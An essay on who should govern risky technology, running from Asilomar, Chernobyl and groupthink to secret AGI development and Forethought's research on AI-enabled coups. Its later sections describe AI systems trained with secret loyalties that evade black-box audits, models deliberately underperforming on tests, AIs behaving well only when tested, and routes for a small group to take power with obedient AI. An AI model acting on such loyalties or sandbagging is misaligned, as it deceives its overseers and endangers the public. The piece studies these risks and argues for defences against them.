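In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded that most of the research should go ahead, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They described four levels of containment. The lowest required only ordinary precautions, such as wearing a laboratory coat and not eating at the bench. The highest required air locks, showers on leaving, and treatment of air and waste. For riskier work, they also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could hardly multiply outside the laboratory.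 They said some experiments should wait, including those that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The day after the conference, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

The scientists deserve credit for voluntarily delaying their own work, but they also decided which questions to discuss. Science for the People, a left-wing group, sent an open letter that denied molecular biologists were capable of "wisely regulating this development alone" and asked for public participation. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). They said a 1972 treaty already covered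 the subject, but they also feared an alarmist reaction. The policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy has argued that the conference may have made it harder for scientists to take the concerns of the wider world seriously (Ford School of Public Policy, *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, 2025).

### Cambridge: citizens decide

Harvard was meanwhile planning a recombinant DNA laboratory at P3, the second-highest level of physical containment under the NIH rules. In June 1976 a local weekly put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called public hearings. He enjoyed fighting the university and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. In *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), MIT's recording of one hearing, he tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople and didn't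 know what the abbreviations meant.

In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported, and set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He picked residents from different backgrounds, including a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. None had experience of biological research, according to Cambridge Day. Sullivan had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutrals because the two sides would spend their time lobbying the neutral members. He had also rejected a panel of scientists because scientists disagreed about the hazards, and he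 thought it would be hard to find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views.

The eight members worked much like a jury. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. They could ask the universities for laboratory plans and, with the city manager's approval, hire consultants. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some additions. The most important addition required P3 experiments to use specially weakened bacteria. The city's new rules also put laboratory technicians on the universities' safety committees and required safety training (National Library of Medicine). The council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and then passed the board's recommendations unanimously, with Vellucci reluctantly voting in favor (Dalton,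 *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

Both sides praised the board. Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, quotes George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, saying it "exercised sober judgement". Wald's colleague Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, had a reservation only about the rule on weakened bacteria, which he thought would be strict enough for P4 work. Other scientists had feared that towns everywhere would pass crippling and inconsistent restrictions. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that the local rules helped the biotechnology industry around Boston, because companies wanted to know what rules they would face before they invested in laboratories and factories. By 2024 ninety communities in the area had such rules.

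The Cambridge board is good evidence that people without a research background can handle a technical question if they have enough time, access to documents, and a chance to hear experts disagree. The board's members reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists, and they gave a formal role to the technicians, who would probably be the first people harmed in an accident. The board also had less reason than the scientists to be lenient about the research. It wrote that, because its membership was broad, concern that universities might lose money or staff was never an issue.

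The lay inquiry, however, adapted guidelines that experts had already written. Sullivan had also chosen its members himself and limited their task to public health in the city. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, complains that the debate almost entirely ignored deliberate misuse. The lay inquiry therefore had much the same gap as the scientists' conference, and choosing different members would not have filled it unless someone had also widened their task. Neither case shows whether experts or the public would be better at spotting a real catastrophe in advance, because the accidents people feared never happened.

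### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly goes further than Cambridge did by choosing its members at random, usually with quotas so that they resemble the population in age, sex and region. The members hear from experts, discuss the evidence in small groups and vote on recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016–2018 had 99 citizens and a judge as chair. After five weekends on abortion, 64 per cent of the members who voted wanted to make it lawful without restriction as to reasons. In a 2018 referendum, 66 per cent of voters supported repealing the constitutional ban. The similar figures suggest that the members' views had not moved far from the public's while they studied the subject. But abortion is largely a moral question, on which Dahl would have given experts no special standing, so the Irish result is weaker evidence about citizens' technical competence than the Cambridge one.

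Assemblies on AI have been purely advisory. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University ran an online forum in which about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. In 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, asked 60 randomly chosen residents to spend three weekends on AI policy. The Cambridge board also gave only advice, but a moratorium was in force while it deliberated, so the universities had good reason to answer its questions.

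Scientists have also tried inviting a wider range of people to their own meetings. More than 300 people, including regulators, social scientists, artists and students, attended a 2025 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. The programme also included biological weapons this time. But the organisers of such a meeting still choose whom to invite, whereas random selection takes that choice away from them.

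### Who should decide about AI?

Small groups now make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without people's consent while claiming to respect democracy. Austin extends the complaint to government in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026). In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies met at the White House, where the companies signed a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves. Austin points out that the agreement involved no legislation or public vote, and that officials and companies both have strong incentives to speed up.

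Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, shares some of this worry. *Sam Altman voices fears* (Wheatley, 2026) reports an August interview in which he warned that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI, and said that the right approach is for people "to deeply control the future". He thinks fear could make the problem worse, because people frightened of losing control of AI may give up a lot of liberty for safety. Torres begins another essay, *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), with Altman's blunter remark that if he were not involved, he would be asking why these people get to decide what happens to him.

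In a more recent interview, which Austin quotes, Altman said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency. He may be right, but this is a judgement about acceptable risk, and running an AI company gives him no special authority to make it for everyone else. Although wide access to AI gives users more control over their own lives, it doesn't give anyone a say in the risks AI creates for people who never use it.

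Polls suggest that many Americans would choose more caution. Austin cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". She also cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place. These answers do not show that people want to make the decisions themselves. Experts would presumably write the independent standards, so the Quinnipiac respondents may well want decisions made by experts who do not work for the companies.

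O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises the claim that superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task) is inevitable and that only its builders can keep humanity safe. That claim is another argument for guardianship, with companies as the guardians. The builders know more about their systems than anyone else, but they also have a great deal of money at stake. The Cambridge city manager left researchers off his board partly because of a similar conflict of interest.

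The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make a more serious case for government discretion in *The Executive Unbound* (2011). They argue that legislatures and courts are too slow and know too little to manage a crisis, so power inevitably passes to the executive. They don't think this has to end in tyranny, because elections and public opinion still restrain a president. The argument fits AI fairly well, since the technology can change a great deal in the time it takes to pass a law, and an official who has seen a company's test results may know things that a citizens' assembly could not. But public opinion can restrain a president only over decisions that people know about. The argument therefore supports officials who act quickly and explain themselves soon afterwards, but gives little support to those who keep their decisions secret.

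## How closed groups miss errors

Officials who keep a decision secret may be wrong even if they are honest and well qualified. People usually discover mistakes because somebody else checks the work. In a closed group few people can check it, and leaders who fear leaks tend to choose people who already approve of the project. Those people may lose money or status if the project stops, and security rules may keep them from learning facts that would worry them.

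### Counting reviewers

Suppose a plan contains a fatal flaw, and each reviewer independently has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. The chance that thirty reviewers all miss it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent, so at least one finds it about 79 per cent of the time. With three reviewers, that falls to about 14 per cent.

Now suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance that all the reviewers share an assumption that hides the flaw from them. The group can succeed only in the other 70 per cent of cases, so its chance of finding the flaw falls to 70 per cent of 79 per cent, or about 55 per cent. Thirty more reviewers of the same kind would raise it to 67 per cent, and adding more could never raise it above 70. But if the extra thirty were equally able outsiders who did not share the assumption, the sixty together would find the flaw about 90 per cent of the time. The percentages are invented,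 but they show why where reviewers come from can matter more than how many there are.

The same condition appears in a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. A group votes between two answers, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time in a group of eleven and about 98 per cent of the time in a group of 101.

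Real voters rarely meet the independence condition. A secret ballot stops them from copying one another, but people who have heard the same witnesses or learned the same methods tend to make the same mistakes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. When the shared evidence is misleading, adding voters makes a wrong verdict more likely. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

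Poor voters can make a majority decision worse, but when a group is looking for a flaw, one person who finds it may be enough, even if weaker reviewers find nothing. Reviewers also raise false alarms, which somebody has to investigate. Extra reviewers therefore help only if the people in charge have the time and willingness to do so.

### Loyalty and groupthink

The best-known theory of how groups suppress doubt is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in 1971. He argued that members of a close-knit group under stress may want agreement so much that they stop examining their plans critically. They keep their doubts to themselves, pressure dissenters and ignore warnings. His examples included the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and President Nixon's attempt to cover up the Watergate burglary.

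A later study of Nixon's advisers suggests that loyalty can have this effect without much friendship. According to *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of the research (Esser, 1998), the psychologist Bertram Raven mapped the relationships within the group and found that its members had little team spirit but badly wanted to belong and were loyal to Nixon. Janis replied that the five men at the centre had been close when they made the important decisions.

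Experiments have given the full theory little support. Janis thought that cohesion, the closeness of the group, was the most important cause, but the eleven laboratory studies in Esser's review found weak evidence for this or none. In some of them, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less, perhaps because people find it easier to contradict their friends. Aldag's *Groupthink* (2022) is harsher, citing a 2000 experiment by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. The experiment supported only two, and seven of the relationships were statistically significant in the opposite direction.

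Insulation from outsiders is the part of groupthink theory closest to secrecy, and Esser found only one laboratory study of it. In that study, insulated groups considered fewer options and made worse decisions, as Janis predicted, but they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often, which he did not predict. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that researchers had still tested only a few of the model's 24 variables adequately.

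The evidence about leaders is better. In several experiments, groups with a directive leader mentioned fewer facts or proposed fewer solutions than groups whose leader encouraged discussion. Accountability may help too. In a 1991 experiment, Kroon and colleagues told some groups that they would have to answer for their decisions. Those groups found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks. A follow-up in 1992 found similar effects among men but not among women.

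Groupthink is therefore a poor default explanation for a secret committee's mistakes. The evidence better supports the narrower worry that a committee may go wrong when its leader announces a preference early to members who do not expect to answer to anyone else.

### The Chernobyl control rods

Sometimes a group does find the flaw, but the knowledge never reaches the people who need it, or nobody acts on it. This happened with the RBMK, the type of Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote the main account, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which also reprints the findings of a Soviet commission.

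Control rods slow a reactor by absorbing neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. In an RBMK reactor, most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When operators pulled one of these rods all the way out, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so as the rod came back down and the graphite pushed the water aside, the reaction briefly sped up in the lower part of the core. If enough rods were fully out, an emergency shutdown could therefore cause a surge in power. The rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

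Engineers saw this effect in late 1983 while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. According to the Soviet commission, they also saw it at that time in Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. The project's scientific manager warned that the effect was extremely dangerous and that a more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about it and said he would correct the design. He did not, and nobody added the precautions he recommended to the operating instructions. The IAEA report says that "apparently the matter was forgotten". It also describes a widely shared assumption that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

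An earlier warning had reached even fewer people. In 1975 an RBMK reactor near Leningrad had an accident that released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. A government commission recommended changes that make sense only if its members understood that the reactor's design was at fault, but nobody told the people running the other plants. The authorities did then require operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core, but operators thought the rule was there to help them balance power across a very large core. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's documentation never mentioned that the emergency system could do the opposite of its job. He had an interest in clearing himself, but the IAEA's advisers also concluded that the operators did not understand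 why the rule mattered for safety.

Conflicts of interest made the problem worse, because the people who had to correct the design had also produced it. The commission found that they had judged the emergency system by how well it kept electricity flowing to the grid, although its purpose was nuclear safety. The Soviet Union had no independent regulator strong enough to overrule them.

Secrecy was only part of the failure, since the plants had received a warning about the rods and nobody followed it up. The IAEA's advisers still blamed the operators for changing a test on the spot when the reactor was in an unexpected state. They said nobody knows for certain what started the final surge, but they thought the falling rods were probably a decisive factor.

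The Chernobyl investigation shows more clearly what outsiders can add. In August 1986, Soviet scientists told international experts in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident by breaking rules. They did not reveal the effect of the control rods. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible and did not try to develop alternatives. Other analysts used the data released in Vienna to try to reproduce the explosion. Some could not get a large enough power surge, so they looked for another cause and suggested the rods. *Time-independent neutronic analysis of the Chernobyl accident*, from Italy's energy agency, is one of the studies that calculated the effect. Soviet experts first acknowledged it in 1987. By then, analysts with incomplete data and no stake in the design had identified the flaw, which the design's owners had known about for more than two years before the accident.

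### The unilateralist's curse

Several closed groups can also do worse together than any one of them would alone, even if they all mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes cases in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Each member judges the step separately and acts if it seems good on balance, so the most optimistic member's judgment determines whether the step is taken.

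Suppose a project's true value is -1, meaning it would do more harm than good. Five actors independently estimate its value, and their errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead by mistake if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42 per cent, so at least one proceeds about 58 per cent of the time. With twenty actors, that figure rises to about 97 per cent.

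Bostrom and colleagues call this in a sense the obverse of Condorcet's theorem. The average of many independent estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the highest tends to be too high, and more so in larger groups. A group can avoid this error by basing its decision on something other than the highest estimate. If the five actors held a majority vote and respected the result, they would go ahead with the bad project only about 3 per cent of the time. Actors who cannot communicate can require a higher estimate of a project's value before they act. A rational actor would reason that its view matters only if everyone else has decided against the project, which is evidence that the project is bad.

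This is an argument against rival secret projects, because groups that hide their work from one another cannot compare their estimates. It also applies to disclosure, because the more people who know a dangerous fact, the likelier it is that one of them will decide to publish it. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published the result, although every government thought to know the mechanism had chosen to keep it secret. The staff thought nuclear secrecy kept the public out of the debate.

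Vetoes create the opposite problem. If any of the five actors could block a project worth +1, at least one would do so about 58 per cent of the time. Giving every reviewer a veto would catch more flaws but also stop many good projects. It is safer to let many people report problems and have a smaller body weigh the reports.

An obvious objection concerns whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imaginary vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know. That seems right, because people with security clearances are not a random sample of those the war affected. Other critics question the unilateralist's curse itself. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that it does not affect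 all agents as such, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to bring it up when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that mavericks may have done more good than harm overall.

### Judging an AI in secret

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued against closed review of AI. The group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed, and he expected the delay to grow as the systems became powerful enough to automate the companies' own research.

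During that time, Kokotajlo argued, only a few dozen people would be working out whether the newest AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would read the reports and choose which concerns to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to consult many outside experts, because each one might leak. He thought the most likely result was an AI with goals its developers did not intend, which the people in charge wrongly believed to be safe. They would have a motive to believe it, since otherwise they would have to admit they had been taking huge risks. The AI might also conceal the problem.

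He recommended that companies publish their internal test results and a safety case, meaning a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally, and let employees criticise the safety case in public. He did not want them to release the model weights. He estimated that this would bring between 10 and 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. (He also argued that secrecy would concentrate power, and he had stopped believing that openness would make rivals race much harder.)

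Kokotajlo compared the decisions ahead with the time when Manhattan Project physicists asked whether the first atomic explosion might set fire to the air. The comparison is awkward for his argument because the closed group got the answer right.

### Igniting the atmosphere

According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility as early as 1942 that an atomic bomb could start a runaway reaction in the air or sea. The bomb's heat might make atomic nuclei fuse, and the energy they released would make their neighbours fuse too. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, who directed the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. He later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

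Teller gave the problem to a colleague, Emil Konopinski. In a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, the physicist Hans Bethe said that Konopinski's work "put the question really at rest". The surviving account of the calculations, report LA-602, dates from 1946, the year after the first test.

The report treats the air as a fire that can spread only if it produces energy faster than it loses it. The most feared reaction was between nitrogen nuclei. Very hot air also contains fast electrons, which radiate energy, and most of this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The report compares the rates of energy gain and loss over a range of temperatures, assuming the worst wherever measurements were lacking. In one version of the calculation, for example, nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide. Even with these assumptions, the losses always exceeded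 the gains.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" described the shrinking of the safety margin at higher temperatures as disquieting, but reaching the most worrying temperatures would have required bombs far larger than any then under consideration. The paper still called for more research because of the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

A small closed group can therefore handle a question on which everything depends. But the physicists had some advantages. One of their own members had raised the problem, and his colleagues took it seriously. They shared the danger, so they had every reason to want the right answer. Above all, they could use known physics to calculate an upper limit on the risk. Kokotajlo points out that nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals an AI will acquire in training, and he expects the arguments about AI to involve "fewer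 calculations and more speculation". The physicists' success is thus only weak evidence that a closed AI project would do as well.

### Kennedy's advisers and some open failures

President Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 is a better test, because it called for judgement more than calculation. After American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, a small group of advisers met in secret for days before Kennedy announced a naval blockade. Janis used the episode as a model of how to avoid groupthink. Many of the same people had approved the Bay of Pigs invasion the year before, also in secret. Secrecy alone can't explain why one decision went so much better than the other.

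The psychologist Clark McCauley, whose analysis Esser summarises, divided the episode into two decisions. The advisers quickly agreed that they needed a tough military response, which McCauley classed as groupthink, but then considered carefully what form it should take. On this reading, the closed group was good at comparing options within a shared assumption and much worse at questioning the assumption, as one would expect from the arithmetic of reviewers. But all these classifications depend on hindsight. If the crisis had ended in nuclear war, historians would probably have found plenty of groupthink in the same meetings.

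Open deliberation can also fail. In the 1970s the trustees of Kent State University in Ohio decided to build a gymnasium annex on an informal memorial to the 1970 shootings there. Although the dispute was public, two researchers found most of the symptoms of groupthink and thought that the trustees had failed to stay in contact with their opponents. Participants in the public hearings in Cambridge on recombinant DNA almost entirely ignored deliberate misuse, as the scientists at Asilomar had earlier. In Vienna in 1986, a large international audience accepted an explanation of the Chernobyl accident that left out the role of the control rods.

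These cases weaken Kokotajlo's estimate of the benefit more than they weaken his general conclusion. If outside researchers have learned the same methods as a company's staff and run the same tests, ten thousand of them may share one blind spot. An AI that behaves well whenever it is tested would mislead all of them, much as misleading evidence can mislead a whole jury. The extra reviewers would be most useful if they brought different methods and could examine more than the model's answers.

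Kokotajlo was not confident in his proposals, and he admitted that they would let some dangerous people learn things sooner. He also accepted that the same small group would still make the final decisions, although he hoped a wider debate would inform those decisions. At Chernobyl, the people in charge already knew about the flaw in the control rods. Publishing it might have shamed them into acting, but only an independent regulator could have ordered them to fix the reactor.

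## How secrecy can help a few people take power

A regulator with the authority to order repairs can correct a closed group's honest mistakes, but such a group is harder to deal with if it wants to escape regulators altogether. Some researchers worry that the people who control advanced AI could use it to take over a country, and that secrecy would help them.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches AI strategy. They think AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. No group that small can do so now, because it would need help from too many people.

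### Why rulers need other people

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, David Hume was surprised that the few govern the many so easily, even though the governed always have force on their side. He concluded that even in the most despotic and military governments, rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". Gene Sharp similarly argued in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* that a ruler needs the cooperation of many groups, institutions and specialists. The review essay *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* adds that people who merely put up with a ruler also keep him in power.

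A small part of an army can carry out a coup partly because the soldiers who oppose it don't know that they are the majority. In a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side, so plotters try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. They may seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, or gather the commanders in a room, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A tenth of the army can win this way even if most soldiers are against it.

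But the plotters still need that tenth, and afterwards they need people to run the country. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which discontent was so widespread that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government. He thinks a US president would find it very hard to get soldiers to help with a coup, because they are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too.

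The political theorist Hannah Arendt foresaw an exception in "On Violence", where she wrote that robot soldiers might "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". The Hannah Arendt Center's commentary on this passage, *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), notes that somebody still has to build, program and maintain the machines. But it argues that programmers and electricians can justify their work to themselves more easily than people who have to arrest and kill dissenters. Forethought has the further worry that sufficiently advanced AI could do the programming and maintenance too.

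AI companies have already begun to use AI for work that used to require human researchers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI writes over 90 per cent of the code added to the codebase of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By August 2026 AI was leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means that AI does most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the results. People still set the overall direction and make the most important decisions, but they see few of the details. Each week AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and people review about 50 of them. An employee who might once have noticed a suspicious project by working on it may now never come across it.

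Armies are much further from replacing people with AI. AI models already support military targeting, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026), but this does not replace soldiers.

### AI that obeys one leader

Forethought describes three risk factors for a coup. The simplest is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to the head of an institution.

Very little has to stay hidden for this to work. In one of the report's scenarios, a head of state argues during an international crisis that military robots should obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. Their developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but give them no clear guidance on what to do if the two conflict. Everyone may know about this gap, so the only secret is the leader's intention to exploit it, and he may not have formed that intention yet. Davidson thinks an American president could even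 make a legal case for such robots. The framers of the Constitution meant to limit the president's control of the military, but they did not write rules for a robot army.

A company's executives could train its AI systems to follow any lawful instruction and not tell the board, customers or government. That could include an instruction to alter the loyalties of future AI systems, which might not be illegal.

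The most useful disclosure in both cases is the model specification, the document that describes how an AI system should behave. For military systems and those that do AI research, Forethought wants developers to show the full document to several independent parties and publish a redacted version. If legislators then learned that the robots were not clearly required to refuse illegal orders, they could object before the robots replaced human soldiers. Disclosure would achieve little if most legislators supported the leader. The report therefore also recommends dividing control of military AI so that nobody commands enough of it to stage a coup.

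Illegitimate power grabs have traditionally needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse, and Anthropic has tried to build the same check into its AI. In guidelines published in January 2026, it asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such a power grab, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The guidelines also describe secrecy as often, though not always, a sign of an unfair process or an attempt to escape accountability. The rule against helping is sensible, but Anthropic controls the training, so outsiders need some way to check that the models it uses internally follow the rule too.

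### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. The system appears to work for its users while advancing the interests of that person or group.

For an AI's secret loyalty to work, it has to stay hidden from most of the company's employees, from auditors and users, and from any army that buys the system. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) argues that public scrutiny and market pressure might deal with a loyalty written openly into a model specification, but are much less likely to work against one designed to evade them.

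Forethought worries most about a chief executive who has replaced the company's human researchers with obedient AI. He could order it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, as the fictional project director Nathan Reeves does in one of the report's scenarios. Each generation could then pass that loyalty to the next, until secretly loyal systems controlled weapons.

Some experimental evidence suggests that simple secret loyalties are possible. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger trained openly available models to favour a particular person or group under specific conditions. Auditors with a realistic amount of information, who could only question the models and study their answers, failed to tell them from ordinary models. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* lists as an open question whether current methods could produce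 a broader loyalty, in which a model uses its own judgement about when and how to help the person or group it secretly serves.

The same summary describes how Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was found in July 2025 to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this. The incident suggests what a secret loyalty might look like in a product people use, though it was not one if xAI's account is true.

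Independent auditors would need access to an AI model's training data, training code and internal workings to expose a secret loyalty. Davidson points out that the evidence can last. Somebody might invent a better test five years later and apply it to a stored copy of the model. The plotters therefore have to fool future auditors as well as present ones, or destroy the records without arousing suspicion.

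Secret loyalties may be easier to counter than misalignment, in which an AI acquires goals that its developers did not intend. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) observes that every secret loyalty has a beneficiary, so auditors can check for loyalty to particular people. The post guesses that about 25 people would be high priorities for these checks, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list included all insiders with access to training. It also suggests monitoring the instructions people give to AI researchers, since a plotter would probably have to tell an AI what to do. These methods would help more against a junior employee than against senior executives, who may be able to bypass the monitoring.

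### Much better AI than everyone else

A small group could also gain power by keeping the best AI for itself. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of companies at the frontier. If AI can then speed up AI research, the leading company may pull far ahead. Its executives could demand unmonitored use of the strongest systems because it makes them more productive. A head of state could demand the same on grounds of national security.

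A small group trying to take power would want to hide how capable its best AI systems were and what it was using them for. It would have to hide this from other employees, rival companies and any parts of the government that were not involved. At present nobody can build a private army in secret, because the work takes many people a long time. If AI could design the weapons and run the factories, far fewer people could notice the work or tell others about it.

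Forethought therefore wants companies to disclose what their AI systems can do, including systems they use only internally, and who is using them, for what, and with how much computing power. Where publishing this information would be dangerous, it wants companies to share it with a significant number of employees, government officials, legislators from all the major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. The auditors should check that the information is accurate. A company's own test results would not be enough, because a secretly loyal system could deliberately do badly on the tests.

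Information alone would not remove the imbalance, because a legislator who learns that a company has a superhuman political strategist still doesn't have one. The report therefore recommends sharing access to the capabilities as well as information about them.

### Power taken in the open

These arrangements depend on secrecy to different degrees. Secrecy creates most of the power of a secretly loyal system, because users who learned of the loyalty could stop using the system or retrain it. An executive with exclusive access to a better AI would still have it after being exposed, so secrecy mostly conceals his power and gives him time to add to it. That time can be decisive, since exposing a hidden army is much less useful once the army is ready to fight. Robots that openly obey the president don't depend on secrecy, because their loyalty is already public.

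Elected leaders have dismantled democracies largely in public. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. In what he calls an executive coup, a head of state fills the courts and the legislature with supporters and changes the law to concentrate power in the presidency, and there may be no single day on which democracy ends. He also cited Hungary as a more recent case, where the government had gradually removed checks on its power.

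Taking power therefore doesn't require secrecy, as Davidson accepts. He even thinks openness may make a coup less risky for a president than for a company. The president claims a legitimate reason for each step and so can't be caught, whereas a single discovery could ruin an executive who relied on secret loyalties.

Openness gives opponents time to resist, but resistance works only if the leader still needs the people who resist. Soldiers who read about an illegal order can refuse to carry it out, but once robots have replaced them, their refusal no longer matters, however much they know. Transparency is therefore most valuable before an institution replaces its people with machines.

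### Would rival companies prevent it?

Competition between AI companies should make a takeover harder. Davidson suggests that two companies with separately developed systems could check each other's AI for secret loyalties. An army could also let one company's AI control a robot and the other company's AI shut it down. The same person is unlikely to have corrupted both AIs. Misalignment is different, because every company might fail to solve the same technical problem.

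This protection would disappear if one company pulled far ahead, and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* considers such a lead more likely than not. The protection would also be weaker than it looked if several arms manufacturers used the same company's AI to design their weapons. A plotter would not need to control every system, either. Davidson thinks 10 per cent of an automated army might be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Rival companies also offer little protection against a president with the authority to decide whose orders all the robots follow.

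A company would face a further obstacle, which Davidson regards as a reason for hope. He expects a modern army to use hundreds of different AI systems to control different kinds of equipment, and he doubts that anyone can yet predict whether a company could make them all secretly obey it. Military contractors would review the designs, and armies already look for foreign sabotage.

Some people have proposed merging American AI development into a single national project. Forethought grants that this could slow the race between companies and make it harder for foreign spies to steal model weights. But nobody outside the project would have comparable AI to check its work. Forethought advises against a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

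### The risks of sharing

Wide access would weaken any one group, but it would also give more people the chance to misuse the technology, and it would worsen the unilateralist's curse.

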